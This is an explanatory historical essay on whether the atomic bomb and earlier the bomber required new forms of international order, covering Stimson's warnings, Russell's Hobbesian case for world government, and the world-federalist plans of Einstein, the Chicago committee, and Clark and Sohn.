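# Whether powerful military technologies require new forms of international order

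## What changed in 1945?

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped an atomic bomb on the Japanese city of Hiroshima, and three days later another on Nagasaki. By the end of the month, people were arguing in print that the weapon had made a world of separately armed, independent states too dangerous to keep. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell published his first article on the bomb that August. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already made a related case privately to the American and British governments during the war. Some who took this view wanted a world government, while others would have settled for an international body in charge of atomic energy. Neither was created. The great powers kept their bombs and came to rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. People still dispute whether that was good judgement or good luck, and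 writers on artificial intelligence have recently returned to the episode as a precedent.

### What people thought was new

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Two scientists in Berlin split uranium atoms in 1938, and physicists quickly saw that if the neutrons from one split atom split others, the chain reaction would release enormous amounts of energy. This research was not secret at first, and physicists published over a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone, according to *Making (Common) Sense of the Bomb in the First Nuclear War* (Farrell, 1995). The hard part was getting enough *fissile material*, the kinds of uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Making it took huge factories, and in wartime only the United States could spare the money and labour for them.

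In the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945), President Harry Truman told the public that one aeroplane had dropped one bomb with more power than 20,000 tons of TNT. A large fleet of bombers could already destroy a city in a night. Jennifer Keene, who introduces the press release for a collection of historical documents, compares Hiroshima with the American fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945, which burned nearly 16 square miles and killed 90,000 people. Hiroshima stood apart because a single aircraft destroyed the city, not because of the number of dead. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), Groves, the general in charge of the project, thought that later bombs might reach 100,000 tons. Hydrogen bombs exceeded that figure a hundredfold within ten years.

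Worry about the bomb's long-term consequences began inside the American government months before Hiroshima. On 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Franklin Roosevelt's death, Secretary of War Henry Stimson gave the new president, Harry Truman, his first full briefing on the project. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) wrote that one such weapon could destroy a city. The United States and Britain held most of the knowledge and raw materials for the time being, but many scientists in many countries understood parts of the process, and someone would very probably find easier and cheaper methods. Smaller nations, or even groups, might then build a bomb in secret and use it without warning, so that a small country could conquer a much larger one within days. Stimson thought no system of control yet considered would be adequate. A workable one would need inspection rights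 and controls inside each country that went beyond anything his government had ever contemplated.

Some of this came true quickly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The forecast about small groups has been less accurate. Fissile material has stayed hard to make, and no non-state group is known to have built a bomb.

### The order it arrived in

*International order* means the rules, institutions and distribution of power that shape how states deal with one another. The order of 1945 rested on *sovereignty*, a state's claim to final authority over its territory, including the right to arm itself. Scholars describe a system of sovereign states as *international anarchy*, by which they mean that no authority above the states can stop them from going to war, not that the system is disorderly.

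Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who gave the classic account of sovereignty, saw that states had no government over them and thought that people could live with this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he reasoned that individuals without a government are so exposed to one another that they have good reason to create one. States without a common ruler still protect their subjects' work and livelihood, so there is less misery and less reason to create such a ruler. Hobbes did think that leagues between states were lawful, and beneficial for as long as they lasted. But his argument assumes that a state can go on protecting its people while it has armed rivals, and the atomic bomb put that assumption in doubt.

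While the bomb was being developed, the governments winning the war were building a new league of states, the United Nations. According to the UN's own history, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed at Yalta in February 1945 on how its Security Council would vote, and they called a founding conference in San Francisco for 25 April. The conference opened on the day Stimson briefed Truman about the bomb. Delegates signed the Charter on 26 June, about three weeks before the first test explosion, when the public they represented still knew nothing of the bomb.

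The United Nations Charter, signed in 1945, set up a system of *collective security*, in which member states promise to act together against an aggressor, using their own national forces. Members give up the threat or use of force against one another (Article 2), but they keep the right to defend themselves until the Security Council has acted (Article 51). The Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace (Article 39). It may call for economic and diplomatic sanctions (Article 41) and, if those would be inadequate, take action by air, sea or land (Article 42). The Council has no troops of its own, so members undertake to lend it theirs under special agreements that they and the Council would negotiate later and the signatory states would have to ratify (Article 43).

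China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats on the Council. Any decision beyond procedure needs the consent of all five, so each can block it with a *veto*. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself. The Council could therefore act against a small aggressor, but not against the United States or the Soviet Union, the two states the rest of the world had most to fear from once both had the bomb. On armaments in general, the Charter gave the Council only the job of drawing up plans.

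### The same argument about the bomber

Older readers in August 1945 had already heard much of this said about aeroplanes. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through", and that the only defence was to kill more women and children, more quickly, than the enemy did. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) shows that the speech rested on a theory of the "knock-out blow", in which hundreds or thousands of bombers would strike the great cities without warning, civilian morale would break, and a country might collapse within days or weeks. Some writers, mostly conservative, answered that Britain needed an air force as large as any within striking distance, while the left generally preferred disarmament. A third plan, to take aviation out of national control, drew support from every party. Churchill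 had spoken in favour of the principle by 1929, and Labour put an "international air police force" in its 1935 manifesto.

Internationalists argued that if nobody could stop bombers, every national air force was a standing threat to its neighbours. An attack might begin within minutes of a declaration of war, and diplomacy was far too slow to halt it. Peace therefore required a permanent force, ready at once and loyal to no single country. Aircraft were the source of the danger, but they also seemed well suited to this force because they had apparently policed large imperial territories cheaply. In *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi explains that internationalists came to see aircraft as the only weapon that could give an international body the power to enforce its decisions. He notes that around the time of the Geneva disarmament conference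 of 1932, some proposals would have had states surrender their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, and keep only light aircraft.

Some of the plans were specific. In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, a scholar of international relations, proposed a single corps that the League would recruit, equip and pay. He thought a thousand aircraft would be enough for Europe at first, at no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European states were spending on their own air forces. Its chief of staff would come from a small country, and its main bases would be in small countries so that no great power could seize them. He wanted it to fly fighters and no bombers, because bombing an aggressor's cities would only make the conflict more bitter. Governments could still convert airliners into makeshift bombers, so most planners wanted civil aviation under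 international control too. One committee designed a corporation, World Airways, to own every civil aircraft and aerodrome in the world.

The objections to an international air force were good ones. J.M. Spaight, a jurist at the British Air Ministry, doubted that any nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace for it. He thought a federation, at least of Europe, would have to come first. Spaight meant this as a difficulty, but Russell embraced it. By 1936 Russell held that permanent peace needed one world government with irresistible force and the sole right to wage war from the air. The journalist H.N. Brailsford, who wanted a world federation of socialist states, feared that the League as it stood would use such a force to impose "a stifling international despotism". Helena Swanwick, a pacifist, argued that a knock-out blow would come without warning, and that the international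 force could then only devastate the aggressor's country and the people in it. Critics raised this objection again when the atomic bomb appeared.

By 1937 Germany and Italy were plainly not going to join the plan, and after the Munich agreement of 1938 L.E.O. Charlton, a retired air commodore and one of its loudest advocates, called for faster rearmament instead. Bombers did terrible damage in the war, but, as Holman points out, it became clear that aircraft alone could not bring victory. Many well-informed people had been confident about the bomber and wrong about how fast it would decide a war, which is a reason to be a little wary of the argument in its later forms. A supporter of the argument in 1945 could fairly reply that the atomic bomb did what the theorists had only imagined the bomber doing.

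A trace of the plan survives in Article 45 of the Charter, which says members are to hold air-force contingents immediately available for joint action. These contingents are national, however, and Zaidi records that no United Nations air force was ever formed. He finds that atomic energy replaced aviation in the internationalists' campaigns after August 1945.

### Three answers to a new weapon

The two episodes suggest three ways states can respond to a weapon they cannot defend against. They can adapt their strategy and leave the international order alone, as advocates of a bigger air force wanted to do in the 1930s and as the nuclear powers later did with deterrence. They can add agreements that limit or ban the weapon, while each state stays sovereign and the others rely on its word and on whatever inspection it allows. Or they can change the order itself by giving some body above the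 states the power to hold the weapon or to prevent war. The line between agreements and a new order is not sharp. Some planners of the 1930s wanted an air force of separate national contingents because it would infringe sovereignty less, but this was really an agreement. Noel Baker's corps would have begun to change the order itself, because it would have owed allegiance to the League alone.

The bluntest case for a new international order in August 1945 appeared in an American weekly, The Nation, within days of Japan's surrender. *Atom Bomb* (1945) argued that no physical protection against the bomb would ever be possible and that rockets would soon carry it. It expected the secret to get out before long, and thought that an American, British and Canadian monopoly would meanwhile frighten other countries into working faster. It asked readers to imagine how this "trusteeship" looked from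 Moscow. It considered making the United Nations trustee of the bomb the minimum step, but far from enough, because the organisation's authority came from a coalition of great powers that had exempted themselves from its rules, and any one country with the bomb could defy it. It concluded that only a new conference to set up a world government with final control of atomic energy would be enough. Some of its evidence was poor (Germany had not been "on the edge of success" with its own bomb), but its guess that the Russians were not far behind was sound.

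The argument for international control is weakest on how to get states to accept it. George Orwell made this objection in 1941, when H.G. Wells was still calling for world control of the air. Orwell agreed that sensible people had long wanted something of the kind. But "the whole question is how we are to get it," he wrote, and none of the five great military powers would think of submitting to it.

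Governments described the danger in nearly the same terms as the magazine had, but they chose agreements. In a message to Congress on 3 October, Truman called atomic energy "too revolutionary to consider in the framework of old ideas" (Truman Library, 1945). On 15 November he and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration (Truman Library, 1945). They accepted that there could be "no adequate military defense" against the new weapons and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. They also accepted that industrial and military uses of atomic energy depend in large part on the same methods, the same problem that airliners had posed. They proposed a United Nations commission that would recommend, in stages, how to exchange scientific knowledge, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic weapons from national arsenals,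 and use inspection "and other means" to protect states that complied.

Yet in the same document the three leaders acknowledged that no system of safeguards could by itself stop an aggressive nation from making atomic weapons, and that only preventing war could provide complete protection. They proposed to prevent war by consolidating and extending the authority of the United Nations. They did not explain how that authority would apply to the five members that held a veto.

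## How does the argument from the bomb to a new order run?

Bertrand Russell had taken up the problem of restraining the great powers three months before Truman, Attlee and King issued their declaration. On 9 August 1945 Russell, then 73 and best known for his work in logic, was writing about Hiroshima for *Forward*, a Glasgow paper that supported the Independent Labour Party. The first half of the article explains the physics. Partway through, he says he has just learned of a second bomb, on Nagasaki, and the rest is about politics. According to McMaster University's *The Atomic Bomb*, a scholarly edition of the piece under Russell's own title, he never reprinted it, and even historians of the anti-nuclear movement have largely overlooked it. Yet it outlines what he argued about the bomb for the next few years.

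### Four premises

Russell (1945), in *The Bomb and Civilization*, did not number his steps, and he left some of them half-stated. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. The American monopoly of the bomb will end within a few years.
2. States that keep the right and the means to fight will at some point fight another great war.
3. A great war with atomic bombs on both sides would end civilised life.
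4. Only an international authority with the sole power to make the bombs can prevent such a war.

He concluded that "either war or civilization must end", and that people had only the few years of the monopoly in which to choose.

Russell was right that the monopoly would end. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain, whose government had secretly decided in January 1947 to build one, followed in October 1952. Russell also predicted, in a House of Lords speech on 28 November 1945, that bombs would soon be much more destructive and much cheaper (Hansard 1945). He explained that joining hydrogen atoms together would release far more energy than splitting uranium, but that it happens only at temperatures like those inside the sun. An atomic bomb produces such temperatures, so he suggested it might set off the larger explosion. Hydrogen bombs work on this principle, and the United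 States tested its first in 1952.

The claim that armed states will eventually fight is much harder to establish, and Russell gave almost no argument for it in August 1945. He had believed it since the First World War. Anta (2022), in *Bertrand Russell*, traces it to a 1916 article in which Russell wrote that there would be war as long as there were many sovereign states, each with its own army. The bomb therefore changed his estimate of how destructive a war would be, but not his view of what causes wars. Two world wars in thirty years were fair evidence for that view. But Willis, in *Russell in the Lords*, points out that when Russell spoke to the Lords again, in April 1947, he called atomic war inevitable if individual nations ran their own nuclear programmes, and offered no military or strategic analysis. Hardly any other British commentator went so far. Russell (1969), in *The Autobiography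 of Bertrand Russell*, remembered making a more modest claim, writing that in 1945 he had warned of the "likelihood" of a general nuclear war, and of certain disaster if one came.

The modest claim might be enough. Russell told the Lords in 1945 that it was "not enough to make war rare", and simple arithmetic shows why he might have thought so. If the chance of a great war is 1 per cent each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Over three centuries it is about 95 per cent. Russell asked the Lords to consider the whole future of mankind and not just the next few years, and over that span a small but constant annual risk makes a great war almost certain.

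But this only works if the yearly risk does not keep falling towards zero. If it began at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the chance of a great war ever happening would be only about 18 per cent. So Russell has to show that the yearly risk will stay above some minimum for as long as sovereign states keep their weapons, and he did not try to. Showing that they have often fought is not enough. His later critics mainly dispute whether deterrence has lowered the risk.

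Russell's account of the war became darker over time. In August 1945 he expected both sides to lose all their large cities, laboratories and centres of government. Civilisation would end, and the survivors would live in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages, without the skill or resources to make more bombs. By December 1947 he was telling an audience at the Royal Empire Society in London that drifting radioactive clouds would kill nearly everyone outside places like Patagonia and the Arctic. In his Spectator column, *Marginal Comment*, Nicolson (1947) called the talk a "funeral dirge". Russell was describing a war fought with the arsenals he expected, not with the few bombs that existed at the time.

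Russell also thought that the timing of the war mattered a great deal. In August he wrote that the next war would endanger all civilised government "unless it comes very soon". If only one side had the bomb, the winner at least would survive. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to prefer an early war to a late one, and Russell later came close to saying so when he proposed threatening the Soviet Union.

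### An authority strong enough to fight a great power

Russell wanted the new authority to control all the world's uranium and to guard the ore with its own troops. As soon as the authority existed, states would hand over every atomic bomb and every plant that could make one. It would need enough armed force to protect all of this. He thought it would then be "irresistible", so wars would cease and the worst would be an occasional short revolt.

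He did not say who would run this authority, how it would make decisions, or whether states would keep their ordinary armies. The plan formally calls for international control of only one technology, but a body that could defeat any country would already have much of the power of a world government.

A treaty banning the bomb would have been far easier to get, but Russell told the Lords that such "paper prohibitions" were useless because nobody could enforce them. A state that seriously expects war does better to cheat whatever its enemy does. If the enemy also cheats, the state avoids facing the bomb without one of its own, and if the enemy complies, the state gains a decisive weapon. The enemy can reason in the same way.

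Inspectors might change that calculation by making cheating hard to hide. By 1947, as Nicolson reports the talk, Russell approved of the Lilienthal report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, and thought that inspection might well stop countries from making bombs in peacetime. He did not see how it could stop them in wartime. If two countries keep the ban but then go to war over something else with ordinary weapons, they no longer have any reason to admit the inspectors. Both know how to build a bomb, and each fears that the other will finish first. The ban has then delayed the bomb only by the time it takes to build the plants. Russell concluded that a world government would have to hold all the major weapons of war, because the only reliable way to prevent atomic war was to prevent all war.

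This is the most important step in the argument, and a good one. It explains why someone might support international control of atomic energy and still think it insufficient, and why Russell would not settle for the United Nations. He told the Lords that he saw no advantage in giving the United Nations the bombs, since it was not a military body "capable of waging war against a great Power".

Viscount Maugham, a former Lord Chancellor, spoke next. He agreed that only the abolition of war would be a complete answer, but feared that a catastrophe would happen while everyone waited for it. As a partial remedy, he proposed that trustees hold a stock of atomic bombs and drop them on any country that used the weapon or was about to. The trustees could be the members of the Security Council, voting without a veto, or just the United States, which he was willing to trust with the bombs "for ever".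 He argued that a future Hitler would then have to think very hard before attacking. Willis finds that Russell's speech fell flat and that no other peer took issue with it, which seems a little unfair to Maugham. His plan is deterrence with only one party holding the deterrent, and it would not require anyone to abolish war first. Its obvious weakness is that nobody could deter the trustee. Maugham also did not explain how to keep the Soviet Union from building a bomb, other than by bombing it.

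Someone could also accept most of Russell's premises and reject force altogether. Six weeks earlier, the Earl of Darnley had put down a motion in the Lords (Hansard, 16 October 1945). He thought that nobody could keep the weapon secret or supervise its manufacture, and that another world war might ruin humanity beyond repair. He concluded that "every variation of the idea of force as a peacemaker" was obsolete, because even an attempt to stop a war by force might be fatal. Russell could fairly reply that an authority with all the bombs would face an enemy with none, but Darnley's worry would still apply while states were deciding whether to hand theirs over.

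### Three ways to get there

Russell considered three ways in which such an authority might come about. The best was agreement, but he wrote, "I fear all this is Utopian." He expected that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would pool its weapons, because each would distrust the other and insist on keeping the means to exterminate it.

Russell's second choice was for the United States, while it alone had the bomb, to compel every other country to disarm, or at least every country that refused a close military alliance with it and the compulsory sharing of military secrets. He expected that this might take one or two short wars, which America would win easily. A new "League of Nations" under American leadership would then keep the peace. He called this "less Utopian and less desirable" than agreement, but better than the obliteration of civilised life. He doubted that it would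 happen, because he thought Washington had too much respect for international justice.

If both of these failed, he hoped that one power would come out of the next world war strong enough to impose a peaceful hegemony on everyone else. He knew that this fit badly with his claim that the next war would destroy civilised government on both sides, and he acknowledged that it could happen only "if any civilized government survives".

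By November he was more hopeful about agreement. He told the Lords that there would probably be no great war for ten years, which left time to persuade the Russians that atomic war would destroy them too. He would tell them how to make the bomb as soon as they were willing to cooperate, but not before, and he thought scientists might get a better hearing in Moscow than politicians would. He also asked his colleagues to consider the Russian point of view. The Russians expected to be alone against everybody else in any dispute, so nobody could expect them to submit to majority votes. This observation is sensible but awkward for a supporter of world government, since an international authority would presumably have to decide by majority vote.

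His list had changed again by December 1947. He now dismissed agreement because the great powers would use their vetoes, and compulsion because it would mean a third world war. That left a federation of right-minded nations. But once this federation was strong enough, it would tell other countries to join or face force, so it too ultimately relied on compulsion. Nicolson noticed this, and also asked who would decide which nations were good when no tribunal existed that all of them would accept.

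### What Russell took from Hobbes

The argument draws heavily on Thomas Hobbes, although Russell did not mention him in his statements about the bomb. Lippincott (1990), in *Russell's leviathan*, shows that Russell had long been thinking along these lines. In Hobbes's account, people without a government often find it safer to strike first than to wait, so even those who want only to be safe end up attacking. The remedy is for all of them to submit to a sovereign so strong that they no longer gain by attacking one another.

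Russell applied Hobbes's argument about people to states. In an essay of the late 1920s, he wrote that people constantly attack each other because they expect to be attacked. He compared states to feudal barons, who fought each other until a king forced them to submit. He argued that a single authority commanding all the world's armed forces would do for states what governments had done for individuals centuries earlier. He drew the connection to Hobbes himself in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), writing that Hobbes's arguments for government, so far as they are valid, are equally valid for international government.

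Hobbes had not taken this step. He also thought that foreign rivals gave a ruler some reason not to abuse his own people, whereas Russell thought that war and the fear of it kept despots in power. In *Power* (1938), Russell wrote that "after anarchy, the natural first step is despotism", and that a single nation would probably have to impose world government before anyone could make it democratic. He expected that people with no foreign enemy left to fear would eventually find ways to restrain their rulers. Trainer, in *Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short*, remarks that a Hobbesian sovereign would probably not have tolerated a rebel like Russell.

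Alan Ryan, who wrote a political biography of Russell, raised the most damaging objection to the analogy. He argued that Hobbes never explains how people who have got into a war of all against all can be expected to get out of it, or shows that they have done better than "exchange the frying pan for the fire". Ryan was discussing Russell's views during the First World War, but Lippincott quotes him in connection with the bomb, where the objection applies with more force.

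Hobbes's state of war is hard to leave because nobody can rely on a promise when no one is there to enforce it. An agreement to set up a sovereign is itself a promise, and whoever lays down his weapons first is at the mercy of anyone who doesn't, so the fear that makes a sovereign necessary also prevents people from creating one. Russell's case against paper prohibitions has the same problem. If states cannot trust each other to keep a ban on making bombs, it is hard to see why they would trust each other to hand over the bombs they have. They could hand them over in small steps to limit the risk at any one time, but the last few steps would be the most dangerous, since a few hidden bombs matter much more when everyone else has none.

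Russell's answer to Ryan was that governments usually begin with conquest. In *Power* he called the social contract "a contract among conquerors", and Hobbes also accepted that people who submit to a conqueror to save their lives owe him obedience. Russell's second and third routes follow this pattern. They could work only while one side had the bomb, because conquering a country that had atomic weapons would mean the war that the authority was supposed to prevent. Lippincott dates the end of Russell's hopes for them to the Soviet test of August 1949. That left only agreement, which Russell had called Utopian and to which Ryan's question applies most directly.

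Lippincott thinks the analogy breaks down at a different point. Hobbes used the war of all against all, which need not have happened, to persuade people who already had a government to obey it. Russell was trying to persuade states to create a government, and the horrors he used to frighten them were a real possibility that his own remedy might bring about.

### States and people

States also differ from people in how easily they can be destroyed. One reason Hobbes thought life without government so dangerous was that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help from others. Before 1945 hardly any state could destroy a much stronger one. Large countries took years to conquer and usually saw the attack coming. The bomb made states more like people in this respect, as Stimson's warning about small countries implied. This seems to be the best reason to think Hobbes's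 argument applied to states after 1945, even if it had not before.

*A history of western political thought*, a textbook, argues from Hobbes's own assumptions, however, that rulers have more to lose than a person in the state of nature. If people want sovereignty above all, someone who already has it would be foolish to risk it in battle. Prudent sovereigns would arm themselves and still avoid war. Strong states might absorb their weaker neighbours, but eventually the survivors, alone or in alliances, would be powerful enough to deter one another. The result would be a fairly stable system with no authority above the states.

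The bomb also supports this argument, because it gives every ruler much more to lose. It therefore makes a surprise attack deadlier and a deliberate war less attractive, and Hobbes gives no way to tell which effect is stronger. Russell assumed in August 1945 that the first would be stronger. He may have expected statesmen to be too frightened or foolish to act on their interests, but then it is puzzling that he hoped to persuade them to give up their bombs by appealing to those interests.

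### Needed and attainable

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that people must create the authority or face ruin, not that they can create it. Russell acknowledged this when he called his plan Utopian. In 1947 he asked why he should discuss world government when so many serious people thought it an illusion, and he answered, "Because I should rather like the human race to survive." Wanting to survive is a reason to look for a way out, but it isn't evidence that one exists. He had told the Lords that governments must first create "the will to have international control", after which the machinery would be easy to build, but creating that will is most of the difficulty.

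If the authority is out of reach or a long way off, partial measures matter much more than Russell allowed when he dismissed the idea of making war rare. On the earlier arithmetic, cutting the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the chance of a great war in the next century from about 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. Over a thousand years the lower risk also adds up to about 63 per cent, so Russell was right that making war rare would not protect people for ever. But it would give them several centuries to look for something better, whereas Russell thought they had about ten years.

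## What kind of world government was proposed, and how was it received?

Russell never said who would run the authority he wanted or how it would make decisions. Others, mostly in the United States, tried to work that out. By 1949 they had a national organisation, several competing plans and more than a hundred sympathisers in Congress, but a few years later they had very little influence.

Advocates of world government disagreed mostly about how much it should do. "Minimalists" wanted a world federation with few powers beyond control of arms and war. "Maximalists" thought that a government with no power over trade or poverty would only protect the countries that were already well off, and that the others would not obey it for long.

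### Reves and Cousins

Many supporters of world government started from *The Anatomy of Peace*, a book by the Hungarian-born publisher Emery Reves. It came out in June 1945, before the atomic bomb was used, so its argument was not a response to the bomb. Reves thought that war breaks out wherever separate groups with equal sovereignty come into contact, whether tribes, cities or nations. The American church writer Richard Fagley, who argued against Reves in *World Government vs. World Community* (1946), quotes his claim that wars between such groups "cease the moment sovereign power is transferred" to a larger unit. Reves thought treaties could not achieve this because each state remains the judge of what it has promised. He believed people needed law, enforced by courts and police.

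Reves's claim that wars end when sovereignty passes to a higher authority turns Russell's comparison with feudal barons into a general rule, and the rule is false. The American states transferred sovereign power to a federal government in 1789 but went to war with each other in 1861. Russia, China and Spain had all had civil wars in the thirty years before Reves wrote. Most governments keep the peace between their provinces most of the time, but the rule doesn't explain why some fail. Reves's critics thought the explanation had little to do with where sovereignty formally lay.

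The book sold very well anyway, and Reader's Digest serialised it. In October 1945 Einstein, Senator J. William Fulbright, the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts, the novelist Thomas Mann and others called for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*.

Norman Cousins, editor of the Saturday Review of Literature, added the argument that the atomic bomb made world government urgent. He published an editorial called "Modern Man Is Obsolete" twelve days after Hiroshima and soon expanded it into a book. Cousins saw that an atomic arms race grows out of distrust and adds to it, but he thought the common fear of the bomb could act as an "atomic solvent" on national sovereignty if the United States took the lead at once. Neither Cousins nor Reves, who gave the movement its theory of war, designed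 a government in any detail.

### Einstein's two plans

In November 1945 the Atlantic Monthly published an article by Albert Einstein, which the broadcaster Raymond Swing ghost-wrote, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*. The New Zealand Herald reprinted it as *Control of Atomic Bomb*. *Control of Atomic Bomb* begins by playing down the novelty of the weapon. Einstein said that sovereign great powers had always been bound to fight sooner or later, and that the bomb only made the problem more urgent. He did not expect an atomic war to end civilisation. Perhaps two-thirds of humanity would die, but enough thinking people and books would be left to start again.

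His plan was meant to be quick. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the only countries with great military strength, would found the government and commit all their forces to it. One American, one Briton and one Russian would negotiate the constitution, with advisers who spoke only when asked, because he thought a group of six or seven would probably fail. The Russians would write the first draft, which might ease their suspicion of the two countries that had the secret of the bomb. Smaller states could join later or stay out. Meanwhile, the United States would keep the secret and announce that it was ready to give it to the new government. He compared giving it to Moscow or the United Nations first to a businessman giving half his money to a prospective partner, who might then set up a rival firm.

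Einstein also wanted this government to intervine inside countries where a minority oppressed the majority and caused the kind of instability that leads to war, and he named Argentina and Spain as examples. He acknowledged that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but he didn't consider that a threat to peace and would have left it alone. The only apparent difference is that the Soviet Union was strong and had to be persuaded to join. The power to intervene is also hard to reconcile with his promise that small states which stayed out would be "perfectly secure".

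Einstein admitted that he feared a tyrannical world government, but said he feared another war more. Immanuel Kant had argued in 1795 that a single power over all nations would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal Ethics & International Affairs, explains that a world tyranny would be worse than an ordinary one because no foreign power could defeat it and its opponents would have nowhere to flee. Einstein's answer works if war is certain and tyranny is only possible, as he believed. If both are only possible, the choice is much harder, because countries have recovered from terrible wars, while a world tyranny might never end.

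By November 1947, when Einstein published his second Atlantic article, the Soviet Union had made it clear that it would resist any authority above states. In that article, *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) now expected that "little civilization would survive" another war. He blamed Washington as well as Moscow, because the American government had refused to rule out using the bomb first unless other countries accepted its terms for international control. He granted that keeping the threat open might deter another country from starting a war, but he thought it also fed Russian fears and made an agreement on control harder to reach.

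The design had changed as well:

- The people of each country would elect their representatives by secret ballot. He would impose no other democratic test.
- Members would pool all their armed forces and keep only local police. Commanders would mix the troops and station them away from home, as Austria-Hungary had done with its regiments.
- The government would deal only with security, if that proved possible, though he suspected that it might need some economic powers later.
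- He hoped to build it out of the United Nations, which would eventually hold atomic bombs, but only to deter an atomic attack.
- No member could leave.

Some of these proposals would not have done what he wanted. He insisted on elections so that representatives would speak for peoples instead of governments. But the Soviet constitution of 1936 already provided for a secret ballot, and voters were given only one candidate. Austria-Hungary was also a discouraging model, since its army broke up along national lines in autumn 1918.

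Einstein admitted that banning members from leaving risked civil war. The federation would have to be willing to fight to keep a country in, perhaps one whose engineers know how to build the bomb. A cautious government would also have less reason to join a federation it could never leave. But if members could leave and rearm, the others would have to prepare for that, and the old fear would return.

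In his boldest change, he now proposed to begin without the Soviet Union if it refused an invitation. To reduce the "great peril" he saw in this, he proposed that the new organisation keep no military secrets, let the Russians send observers to every session, and welcome them as members whenever they chose to join. He thought so many different countries together would be less likely than a single state to start a war. He had also heard that the Russians fight hard against things they dislike but adapt once they cannot stop them.

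This would probably not have reassured Stalin, since observers could have reported the federation's decisions but not prevented them. To Moscow, a federation of most of the other industrial countries, with pooled armies and the only atomic bombs, would have looked like a hostile alliance whatever its founders intended. Fagley had made the same complaint in 1946 about a minority at a conference in Dublin, New Hampshire, who wanted to start with a union of democracies. He asked how such a union would attract the Russians if they already feared talk of world government. Russell objected for the opposite reason. When Einstein wrote to him in November 1947, Russell declined to collaborate and answered that it was useless "to make any attempt whatever to conciliate Russia".

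### Chicago, and Clark and Sohn

A committee at the University of Chicago produced the most ambitious design, the *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*, published in March 1948. Robert Hutchins, who ran the university, chaired the committee, and Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, an Italian writer in exile, did much of the drafting. Under the plan, voters would elect a convention with one delegate for every million people. The convention would meet every three years to choose a president and a council of 99, with nine members from each of nine world regions and 18 from anywhere. A separate body under the president would control the armed forces, and an official called the Tribune of the People would defend minorities and individuals against the government.

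The Chicago draft proposed a world government with broad powers, including the power to tax, manage money and credit, regulate migration and approve changes to borders. Its declaration of duties and rights made earth, water, air and energy the common property of the human race. Hutchins and Borgese believed that peace would not last without justice. They had a point, because poor countries and colonies had little reason to join a police force whose main job would be to guard the existing distribution of wealth. But every power that made the plan fairer also made it harder for the strongest countries to accept, since a senator who would not give up the bomb was unlikely to give up control of immigration.

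Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer who had organised the Dublin conference, took the minimalist side. He and Louis Sohn, a professor of international law at Harvard, spent years rewriting the United Nations Charter article by article, and Harvard published the result in 1958 as *World Peace through World Law*. Under their plan, all countries would disarm completely over about twelve years, in stages and under inspection, keeping only lightly armed police. A standing United Nations force of 200,000 to 600,000 volunteers would then be the strongest army in the world, though it would be much smaller than the United States military of the time, which had about 2.6 million people. Clark and Sohn limited the share of the force that could come from any one nation, to stop a country from capturing it from within.

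Clark and Sohn also proposed abolishing the veto and giving countries different numbers of votes. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would each have 30 in the General Assembly, and the smallest members would have one. This favored the superpowers more than the Chicago rule, under which China would have sent nearly four times as many delegates as the United States. It was also far less democratic, because an American's vote would have counted for nearly four times as much as a Chinese citizen's. Unlike Einstein in 1947, Clark and Sohn wanted to wait until the four largest countries had all ratified the plan before starting.

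| | Einstein, 1945 | Einstein, 1947 | Chicago draft, 1948 | Clark and Sohn, 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Military matters, and intervention against oppressive minorities | Security only, if possible | Security, tax, money, migration, borders | Mainly disarmament and its enforcement |
| Representation | Not specified | Deputies elected by secret ballot | One delegate per million people; council balanced by region | From 30 votes down to one |
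| Armed force | All the forces of the three great powers | Members' forces, pooled and mixed | Federal forces under a separate body | 200,000 to 600,000 volunteers |
| Leaving | Not specified | Forbidden | No procedure for it | Forbidden |
| Start without the Soviet Union? | No | Yes, if it refused | Not specified | No |

All four plans needed the consent of at least one government that had good reason to refuse. Clark and Sohn wrote the most detailed plan and published it when the movement behind them had been shrinking for eight years.

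### How many people wanted it?

In August 1946 Gallup asked Americans whether the United Nations should be strengthened to make it "a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations", including those of the United States. Fifty-four per cent said yes and 24 per cent said no. A year later, 56 per cent said yes and 30 per cent said no. A majority therefore supported something close to Einstein's plan, though opposition grew faster than support as more people made up their minds. The question did not mention foreign troops on American soil or what would happen if the Russians stayed out, issues that would have dominated a campaign on a real treaty.

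Five groups merged in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists. Their first president was Cord Meyer, a young Marine veteran who had lost an eye on Guam. By 1949 they had about 47,000 members in some 720 chapters. That was a respectable size for a pressure group, but only roughly one American in 3,000, so very few of the people who answered yes to Gallup had joined.

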